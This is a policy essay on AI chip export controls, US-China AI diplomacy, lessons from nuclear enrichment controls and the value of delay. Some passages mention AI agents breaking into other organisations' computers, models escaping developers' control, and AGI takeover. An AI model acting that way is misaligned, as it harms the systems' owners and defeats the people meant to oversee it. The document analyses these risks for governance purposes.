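The usual objections are that denying chips to China costs American companies sales and pushes China to make its own. How much these objections should count depends on how much a lead in AI matters. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that the right policy depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or about to level off. They favoured tightening controls as far as enforcement allows if China is racing and superintelligence is achievable.

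Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts that framing but draws the opposite conclusion. It grants that a blockade might be worthwhile if the United States could reach superintelligence within a few years using chips nobody else had. But the paper finds that progress has slowed to modest gains, and argues that the controls would therefore just give Chinese firms the high end of the world's biggest chip market. It adds that China's Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips, and that model makers increasingly sell similar products and compete on price.

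The premise about slow progress was out of date within months. By September Amodei was writing that AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He has an interest in saying so, but the companies' reports on automated research support his claim, as do the pauses some of them ordered after their own agents broke into other organisations' computers. On the Brookings test, the case for denial is therefore stronger than it was in February 2026. The Brookings point about cost still holds for anyone who expects superintelligence to take decades.

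A short timeline also raises the risks of denial. If superintelligence is close enough to justify a blockade, it will also frighten the blockaded state, which might then sabotage its rival's project, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. A policy that leaves China a few months behind, aware that it is losing and with no way to join in, could make such an attack more likely than a policy that nobody enforced.

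Denying chips to a rival also doesn't address the dangers AI poses no matter who owns it. The American rules, for example, do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control in California. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington's early concern with preventing AI misuse in general turned into a policy of slowing China.

### Binding the leaders, and the problem of cheating

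The argument for universal limits starts from that gap. If a badly aligned superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it, a rule that exempts the most likely builders misses most of the risk. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan, arguing that risks on the scale he describes don't stop at the border of a democratic alliance. It proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification before the next large jump in AI ability, and that a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition then be given the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

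The standard objection to an agreement is that a rival would sign and then cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly for this reason. Supporters answer that arms control has worked between enemies who distrusted each other completely, because each side could count the other's missiles. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. It argues that verification technology would let the US and China slow down without relying on naive trust.

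Cheating matters less if the honest side has time to respond. If a cheater needs *m* months to turn a secret programme into a decisive advantage, and inspectors need *d* months to discover it, a deal is tolerable when *d* is comfortably smaller than *m*. A one-year lead adds roughly a year to the *m* of a cheating rival, so it can protect the leader. China lacks that protection because a secret American programme would start ahead. China would therefore need better verification than the United States to feel equally safe, and a treaty that froze both countries at their current positions would keep it in second place.

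The history of nuclear arms control casts serious doubt on the idea that a large lead makes talks easier. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered at the United Nations to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled nuclear materials. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Stalin had other reasons to refuse, but the episode shows that a weaker power can prefer catching up to signing an agreement.

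There is some evidence on the other side, at least about starting talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve AI discussions with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the Plan A proposal, suggests limiting American companies first and extending the limits abroad later. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible for models near the frontier, given how much Chinese laboratories seem to rely on distillation. The argument doesn't cover a Chinese laboratory that makes advances independently.

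### Offering access in return for restraint

The NPT's bargain grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the idea to AI. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and using export controls and better security to keep outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments.

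This combines the two kinds of regime, since members accept limits and countries that stay out are denied chips. MIRI's draft agreement has the same structure. The important difference from CoCom is that a country can end the embargo against it by joining.

Access is useful in a bargain only if it is worth having and the supplier can withdraw it. Canada could not withdraw the reactor it had supplied to India for peaceful purposes, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion. A buyer likewise keeps its chips after a deal breaks down. Rented computing suits such a bargain much better because the owner can end the service the same day. In November 2026, however, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

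It isn't clear that China's government would accept chips in return for signing the treaty. For most of 2026 it kept out H200s that American officials had licensed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the small number of orders to China's effort to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies are keener, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But the decision to sign would be the government's, and it seems to value independence more than speed. The offer would probably do more for middle-sized countries with no chip industry and no prospect of one, which are the countries the NPT's promise of technology was mainly for.

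### What cheaper training does to each regime

The length of the lead that denial can protect depends on how fast training gets cheaper. If the leader has *r* times as much compute as its rival, the formula for the life of a training limit also gives the time the rival needs to match the leader's present model:

lag in years = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

where *g* is again the yearly factor by which the compute needed falls. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. With r = 11, the lag is 26 months at g = 3 and 16 months at g = 6. At MIRI's overall estimate of 20 it is under ten months, and at 60 it is seven. If China's compute also doubled each year, the lag at g = 3 would fall to 16 months.

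So Anthropic's target of at least a year requires *g* to be 11 or less even if China's stock of chips stops growing. The formula assumes both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest runs, so China could shorten the lag by concentrating its chips on one project. The leader would keep its lead in this calculation, since it would have moved on to better models by then. But if the present model is already dangerous, a second country would have one like it seven months later.

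Cheaper chips and better methods together cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of 4.5 to 15 each year, on the main estimates. At those rates, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in 1.7 to 3.1 years. Governments and large companies can afford $100 million, but thousands of firms, universities and criminal groups can afford $1 million. Most of them are in countries that American rules don't target, so a denial regime would hardly affect them. To stop them, the United States would have to restrict its own citizens and its allies, which would in effect create a universal regime.

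Universal rules have to reach more people as training costs fall. At first, a treaty between the United States and China would cover most of the problem, because the two countries hold about 82% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022, by Epoch AI's figures. But the other 18% of a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents is 2.7 million, enough for 27 clusters of 100,000 chips, or 270 clusters if a tenth of the chips were enough to train the same model. The countries that host those chips would have to join before training costs fell that far, and each would need inspectors able to find small owners.

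Including more countries also raises the chance that one will refuse, or lack the police to enforce the rules. CoCom avoided that problem because it needed only the suppliers to cooperate. As long as a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, the suppliers can require buyers to join, though China's own chip industry weakens this leverage.

As training costs fall, denying chips to rivals fails sooner than a regime that binds everyone. Denial stops serving its purpose once a second or third actor can train a dangerous model, which could happen only months after the first does. A universal regime can survive that, but it fails once the hidden chips in some badly policed country are enough to train such a model. It outlasts denial only if the leaders in AI accept limits early, while the number of parties is still small.

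### US-China talks after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described both in almost the same words, except that the White House wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthroughs but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

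Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first dialogue in September. By mid-November the incident hotline was not yet working, and senior officials were still contacting one another directly, VOA reported. Neither government has defined what counts as an incident or named who would answer. The definition matters because the hotline would be most useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems on their own, and the first government had to convince the second that it was not attacking.

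The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was friendly, although it came three days after the American rule on remote access to chips and two days after Beijing threatened countermeasures. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese account mentions neither the chip controls nor any particular safety mechanism, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

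At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, though he conceded that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the most concrete result, an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, does not appear in any written statement. Bessent described it on television the next day.

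UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next round of their dialogue for 27 November and that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent had said the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help a treaty, because the two countries would need shared tests to agree on which models were dangerous. But nothing on the agenda would limit training in either country, and Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

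Beijing speaks more favourably of international rules than Trump does, but that doesn't mean it is ready to accept limits. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, senior Chinese experts rejected the American executives' calls for a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes first and that rules should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Both experts favour working with the United States on safety, and incident reporting is a modest goal that people on both sides want.

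### Whether denial helps or hinders a treaty

A universal regime would benefit from some of what Washington has built for its controls, such as checks on data centres' customers, location checks on chips, and investigators who know how smugglers work. Denial has also kept down the number of chips in China, so a treaty agency would have fewer to register.

The tools for enforcing compute controls are American, but an agreement between rivals needs tools that both sides trust. Chinese regulators already suspect Nvidia's chips of having back doors. Denying China chips also gives it a reason to build a supply chain that outsiders can't monitor.

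Above all, denying chips to rivals creates hidden compute. A Chinese company that could buy chips openly would have no reason to get them through a front company with false papers. If the United States and China signed a treaty, inspectors would have to find hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips whose owners had spent years concealing them. An amnesty might bring many of them into the open, though perhaps not the most important ones.

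The effect on trust is harder to measure. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper, accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, asked about the declaration by Washington and its nine partners, objected to exclusive groupings. The Global Times, another state newspaper, called Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier an attempt to curb China's AI, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. State media would say such things under almost any American policy. The leaders met three days after a major new restriction, so denial hasn't stopped the talks. But denial makes it easy for Beijing to see any proposed limit as a way to lock in the American lead, and Amodei's wish to keep that lead gives this view some support.

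None of the American chip controls since 2022 offers China relief in exchange for limits on its own AI training. The promise of H20 licences in 2025 came during talks over rare earths, so China has learned the wrong lesson, that it can get chips by holding back minerals.

The United States could instead publish its terms for relaxing the controls, such as inspections of large data centres and a shared limit on training. China might refuse, but the offer would give the controls a purpose that other countries could support, and the American government would have something to trade. The offer would be credible only if American companies faced the same limit. Trump has ruled out global rules, although the Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. At the end of November, Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous models at home and to pass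 three bills that would tighten controls on chip exports.

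## Nuclear controls after enrichment got cheaper

Supporters of chip controls often compare AI chips with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Governments have restricted that material since 1945, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But uranium enrichment, one of the two routes to bomb material, became far cheaper and far easier to hide within about twenty years, and the same change in AI training now threatens chip controls.

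Sastry and colleagues compare AI development to uranium processing. Mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both chains include a slow, expensive step that governments can watch. Strictly, though, a chip corresponds to an enrichment machine rather than to uranium, because it does the processing. Controls on enrichment machines are therefore the closer precedent, and they have worked less well than controls on uranium.

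### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5% of that isotope, and bombs usually need around 90%. The two main isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1%, so a plant has to separate them in many small steps.

The American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built during the Second World War, pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each pass separated very little, and pumps had to recompress the gas before the next one. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. It separates more at each step, needs much less pumping, and uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same result.

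*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes figures from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT. The Oak Ridge plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

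Foreign intelligence agencies could hardly miss an enrichment plant like Oak Ridge, but one that fits in a cafeteria is easy to hide. AI projects are also becoming easier to hide, since one large diesel generator can already power a thousand H100s.

### How the suppliers responded

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of goods that they will sell only under certain conditions, such as international inspection, and each government enforces the lists through its own export laws. At first the lists mainly covered equipment made specially for nuclear use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly with industrial equipment bought abroad. The group then added a list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

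Iraq had hidden its programme while accepting inspections of its declared sites, so in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Additional Protocol. States that accept it give inspectors more information and let them visit undeclared sites. In May 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop suspicious shipments. According to RUSI's *The nuclear black market*, 16 countries were taking part by mid-2005 and had made 11 interdictions.

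Each of these measures came after someone had evaded the earlier ones. Pollack (2011), writing about missiles, criticises interdiction for the same reason, since governments began to organise it systematically only in 2003.

### The Khan network

In the 1970s, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took Urenco's centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. His Dutch colleague Frits Veerman reported him and lost his job. Khan later led Pakistan's enrichment programme and, from the 1980s, sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

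Khan's network offered parts, advice and customer support in one place. His laboratory reportedly printed colour brochures and provided technical help around the clock, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. The network's suppliers worked in several countries, and the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* concludes that they circumvented the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls.

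Spies eventually exposed the network. The CIA penetrated a company in Malaysia that was making centrifuge parts. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* describes how the CIA and Britain's MI6, helped by an inside source, arranged for Italian coastguards to stop the *BBC China* on 4 October 2003. The German-owned ship was carrying some of those parts to Libya. Two months later Libya renounced its weapons programmes, and its disclosures exposed much of the rest of the network. Inspectors in Iran had also noticed that the centrifuges at its Natanz plant resembled Urenco's, according to openDemocracy.

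Even then, investigators had missed a branch in South Africa. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that police raided a factory near Johannesburg in September 2004 and found a two-storey steel system for running 1,000 centrifuges, packed in 11 freight containers for Libya.

RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* finds that no comparable network has appeared in the two decades since the Khan network was broken up. But Iran had already bought centrifuge drawings and sample machines from the network in the late 1980s, and has since developed at least ten models of its own and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium.

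### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled goods. The design dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing has long been good enough to produce it. His evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and declassified American and British government studies. Since hidden centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, he concludes that institutions built around controlling technology are inadequate and that policy may have to focus again on why states want nuclear weapons.

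Kemp said in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and some, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. The remaining difficulty is organisational, because a state must know how to run a research programme. Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this. He recommends reducing the threats that make states feel they need a bomb and strengthening the stigma against having one.

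Some experts give suppliers a bigger role than Kemp does. At an event hosted by Carnegie (2010), four years before Kemp's article, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright stressed that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes alone and usually get help from other states, firms or smugglers. The experiences of Khan's customers support both positions. Iran started with foreign drawings, as Kroenig and Albright would expect, and then improved the machines itself. Libya ordered most of a plant but still made almost no progress.

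Kemp's history also can't show how many governments the controls discouraged from starting a programme. A state that buys parts abroad exposes itself to informers, as Libya did, so controls that only force a programme to use smugglers may still help investigators find it. A state that makes everything at home avoids that risk.

Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls Kemp's article well researched but doubts that one study will settle an argument that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945. He favours putting more emphasis on motives. Kemp concedes that technical barriers can add to the problems of a badly organised programme. On the evidence, supply controls probably can't stop a competent, determined state, but they seem able to delay it and to stop a less competent one.

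Delay has been very valuable in the nuclear case. Iran began regular enrichment at Natanz in 2006, almost two decades after it got centrifuge drawings from A.Q. Khan's network, though nobody knows how much of that time the controls added. By contrast, leading open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

### Where chips differ from uranium and centrifuges

Chips are much harder to make than centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. In this respect, the comparison with nuclear controls understates how strong chip controls are. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that chips are not equivalent to uranium or plutonium, because smugglers move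 them in bulk and Chinese firms can eventually learn to make them. This is a fair objection to permanent controls, but a weaker one to controls meant to last several years.

Chips also go out of date, while enriched uranium keeps for millions of years. At the recent improvement rate of 49% a year, a new chip does about seven times as much computing per dollar as one from five years earlier, so a country cut off from new chips falls behind even if it keeps all its old ones. But better training methods make old chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given training task falls threefold a year, a chip that survives for five years can do a job that would have taken 243 such chips at the start. A hidden stock of uranium, by contrast, is enough for about the same number of bombs whenever its owner uses it.

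This difference undermines one of the inspectors' main calculations for AI. Breakout time is the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The amount needed hardly changes, so a state shortens its breakout time mainly by installing more or better centrifuges or by stockpiling partly enriched uranium, and inspectors can measure both. An AI developer's breakout time shrinks as training needs less compute, even if nothing changes on site. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a cluster that needs a year to train a dangerous model today would need four months after one year and about six weeks after two. At that rate, the compute needed falls roughly fiftyfold every three and a half years, about as much as the switch to centrifuges cut the electricity needed for enrichment.

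The sharpest difference is that people can copy a trained model. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, because the material is so hard to make. Published weights let a moderately skilled person skip the equivalent step, which is training the model. Secrecy offers limited protection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, reports Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even from laboratories guarded like Los Alamos.

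Inspectors would lose some of their best instruments too. Ansari matches the IAEA's main tools with tools for chips:

| Nuclear tool | Counterpart for chips | Main weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Chip register | Doesn't record copies of models |
| Sampling for traces of uranium | Monitoring of electricity use | Shows roughly how much computing, not what it was for |
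| Site inspections | Site inspections | Can count chips but can't see past training runs |
| Controls on enrichment equipment | Controls on the chip supply chain | Weakens as China builds its own |

Detectors at a port can sometimes find uranium because it is radioactive, but a crate of chips looks like any other electronics. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a uranium sample is to distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that a data centre contains no physical trace that would distinguish permitted from forbidden computing, so it favours controls built into the chips.

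Chips are also harder to control because they have more civilian buyers. Enriched uranium goes mostly to power companies and governments, and hardly anyone outside the military needs bomb-grade material, while chip companies sell to customers in almost every industry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) considers the lack of a sharp line between civil and military AI a basic flaw in the nuclear comparison. A supplier can sell a country low-enriched fuel without giving it bomb-grade material, but chips sold to a hospital group can also train a dangerous model. Smuggled chips are harder to intercept, too. Stopping one ship helped to end Libya's programme, but chips reach China through many separate deals, so seizing one shipment would change little.

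### Which lessons carry over

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can help identify early which policies can't work for AI. The part that transfers least is the confidence that a good set of accounts, once complete, will remain useful for decades.

Spies and informers found Khan's network after export paperwork had failed to reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar point about secret data centres. It argues that searches for them would help but are unlikely to be enough to verify an agreement, because AI chips will probably be too easy to hide, and it suggests that whistleblowers could reveal what searches miss. Veerman's treatment shows why whistleblowers would need legal protection before they come forward.

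Keeping the machines in a few places also works for both technologies. Most countries with nuclear power buy enriched fuel from a few suppliers and do not run enrichment plants. Barnett similarly suggests steering small chip buyers towards renting, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that access to computing can stay wide even if the chips are in a few places.

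Governments could also review new methods before they spread, but they have often failed to do so. General Electric acquired the rights to Silex, a laser method of enrichment, in 2006. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, criticises American regulators for licensing it while largely ignoring the risk of proliferation. An American company had earlier given up on its own laser programme after 27 years and more than $2 billion, so few people expected much from the technology. AI methods don't go through a licensing office, and researchers can publish them immediately.

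The most relevant lesson now is that chip controls would have to improve faster than nuclear controls did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It says policymakers don't have to commit soon, because tighter export controls would preserve the option. Tighter controls would preserve some of that option, but suppliers lose leverage as older chips become sufficient and China makes more of its own. Suppliers of nuclear equipment tightened their rules over three decades, mostly after failures, while the basic centrifuge became only gradually easier to build, if at all. Chip rules that took as long to improve would end up covering chips that no longer mattered.

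Kemp's remedy, addressing the motives for building a bomb, is the hardest to transfer to AI. Most countries that could build a bomb have been content not to, whereas leading AI companies openly aim for AGI and investors pay them to pursue it. AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so buyers always have a reason to want more. It concedes that superintelligence might be an exception.

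Fear could eventually change those motives. A bomb mainly threatens other people, but an AI system that can't be controlled also threatens its builders, so a government that believed in the danger would have a selfish reason to stop. Few governments act as if they believe it. According to several works in Hatz's review, the bombing of Hiroshima gave states a shared picture of what nuclear weapons do, and there has been no comparable event for AI.

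## What a delay is worth

Export controls may have delayed some nuclear programmes by many years. Chip controls would probably cause shorter delays, from months to a few years on most estimates of how fast training gets cheaper. The value of a delay depends on how people use the time and whether they can prepare for the danger.

### Why the biggest spenders meet new dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how abilities spread. A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute, and

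performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Chips and methods improve, so both functions rise over time. This has an access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. It also has a performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year, so the largest spenders keep moving ahead. The access effect can be very strong. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

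Suppose a leading company can spend $1 billion on a training run and a smaller one can spend $10 million. A dangerous ability X takes a $1 billion run today, and a worse one, Y, would take $100 billion. If better chips and methods together cut costs 4.5-fold a year, the low end of the main estimates, the two companies reach these abilities as follows:

| Years from now | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Leader can train | Smaller company can train |
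|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 billion | X | Neither |
| 2 | $49 million | $4.9 billion | X | Neither |
| 3.1 | $10 million | $1 billion | X and Y | X |
| 6.1 | $100,000 | $10 million | X and Y | X and Y |

The smaller company stays 3.1 years behind. If chip controls cut what its money can buy tenfold, it gets X a year and a half later than it otherwise would. If costs fall 15-fold a year, it is 1.7 years behind, and the same controls add ten months.

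Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest spenders most closely, because new dangers will usually appear in their models first. The paper's basic model assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. In practice, the leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods, which widens their lead. If a model's weights are released or leaked, others catch up to that model at once. Some dangerous models may also need little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, and similar tools might help someone design a pathogen.

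### When a lead stops helping

A company that stays 3.1 years ahead is safer only if the danger depends on who is ahead. Fogelson and colleagues work out when a lead in compute gives a lasting lead in performance. They let the leader's effective compute grow as C₀ × b^t and a smaller developer's as C₀ × a^t, with b > a > 1. They call a measure of performance P "meek" if

P(C₀ × b^t) − P(C₀ × a^t) → 0 as t grows

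and "mighty" if the gap persists. Any measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers approach the same maximum. With mild conditions on its growth, a measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which hardly grows at all. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, log log C rises from 4.01 to 4.09.

In chess, for example, the best programs may keep improving for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so their extra strength makes no difference against a human.

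The same two models can look equal on one measure and far apart on another. By Fogelson and colleagues' reckoning, halving a model's errors takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so a leader with 100 times as much compute makes about half as many errors. Suppose that an attack takes 30 steps, that every step must succeed, and that errors are independent:

| | Errors per step | Chance of completing the attack | Steps it can complete half the time |
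|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller developer, now | 2% | 55% | 34 |
| Leader, now | 1% | 74% | 69 |
| Smaller developer, later | 0.2% | 94% | 346 |
| Leader, later | 0.1% | 97% | 693 |

The leader can always do tasks twice as long, which may be worth a lot commercially. But its advantage on the 30-step attack shrinks from 19 percentage points to 3. If the damage comes from completing that attack, the later models are about equally dangerous.

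Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for dangers of this fixed kind, compute controls delay a rival but don't permanently hold it back. Other dangers are relative. More compute may keep increasing the number of targets an attacker can hit, or improving how well its model copes with active defenders, so a lead in these areas can last. Even when a rival will eventually catch up, the gap can grow for some time before it shrinks, so a government might have a real advantage for years and wrongly take it to be permanent.

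### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, bases a policy argument on this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed nonproliferation rules aimed at terrorists. She agrees that one AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic, but thinks that trying to deny terrorists a fixed ability indefinitely would fail and would damage freedom. She compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a small bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

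She proposes treating the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to prepare. In her account the buffer starts once people can clearly foresee the ability, which may be before any model has it:

buffer = date the ability is widely available − date defenders can clearly foresee it

Governments can give defenders more time by delaying the spread of a new AI capability or by identifying it earlier. Keeping the newest models private for a while delays the spread, and Toner supports this limited kind of nonproliferation. Testing and forecasting give earlier warning. Forecasting may add more time than keeping models private, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If defenders have six months between a model's appearance and the point when anyone can run an equivalent on their own computer, a reliable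 warning a year before the model appears would give them eighteen months.

Toner suggests defenders could use the buffer to train the operators of power and water systems, build the best AI into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a large cyberattack. They could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and preparing factories to make vaccines quickly. She says experts would choose better measures than hers.

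Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give this a more general form. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an ability while taking its spread as given. Their three kinds of measure act at different points:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use rarer, for example by catching and punishing attackers.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by repairing software.
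- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid.

Expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success, so halving all three would cut it to an eighth. Together, several imperfect measures can therefore reduce a danger that nobody can fully contain.

Adaptation is usually slow, though. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. A buffer of a few months is enough to repair some software or start screening DNA orders, but not to build vaccine factories or replace the old computers that run a power grid.

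### What defenders did with Claude Mythos

Project Glasswing is the best recent test of a buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. In June it extended the offer to around 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. Within weeks Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. By October the total was over 135,000, including more than 33,000 rated high or critical. The organisations had released some 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If each patch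 fixed one serious flaw, nearly 24,000 serious flaws remained, and patching them at the same pace would take another 15 months. This estimate is optimistic, since some patches surely fixed minor flaws and the scanning continues.

The public record looks much worse. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes against 26,153 findings that Anthropic claimed in September. Only 2,096 of the findings had reached the people who maintain the software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that fixes had risen to 217 by November. The October figures come from a survey of 33 organisations and Garrity's from Anthropic's public reporting, so the two counts probably cover different flaws. A company can repair the flaws it finds in its own code, but flaws in other people's code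 have to wait for those people to repair them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers already had similar tools and restricting Mythos achieved little.

If open models trailed Mythos by the four to seven months that AISI measured, defenders had until between August and November, or perhaps longer after so large a jump. Either way, they used the time, but most of the known flaws were still open at the end of it. More months would have helped, but more people to check and install repairs might have helped as much, and a government can pay for those people without controlling chips.

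### When one system is enough

Adaptation depends on society surviving the first failures and learning from them. That is a reasonable expectation for most cyberattacks, but an AGI that escapes human control and is strong enough to stay out of it might leave nobody able to learn. Toner says her argument covers misuse and not AI takeover, where people have no comparable experience to draw on.

Pilz and colleagues add that even if every leading company recognised that a certain kind of model was uncontrollable and declined to use it, the access effect would still enable more and more others to build one. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection that holding back only postpones the deadline.

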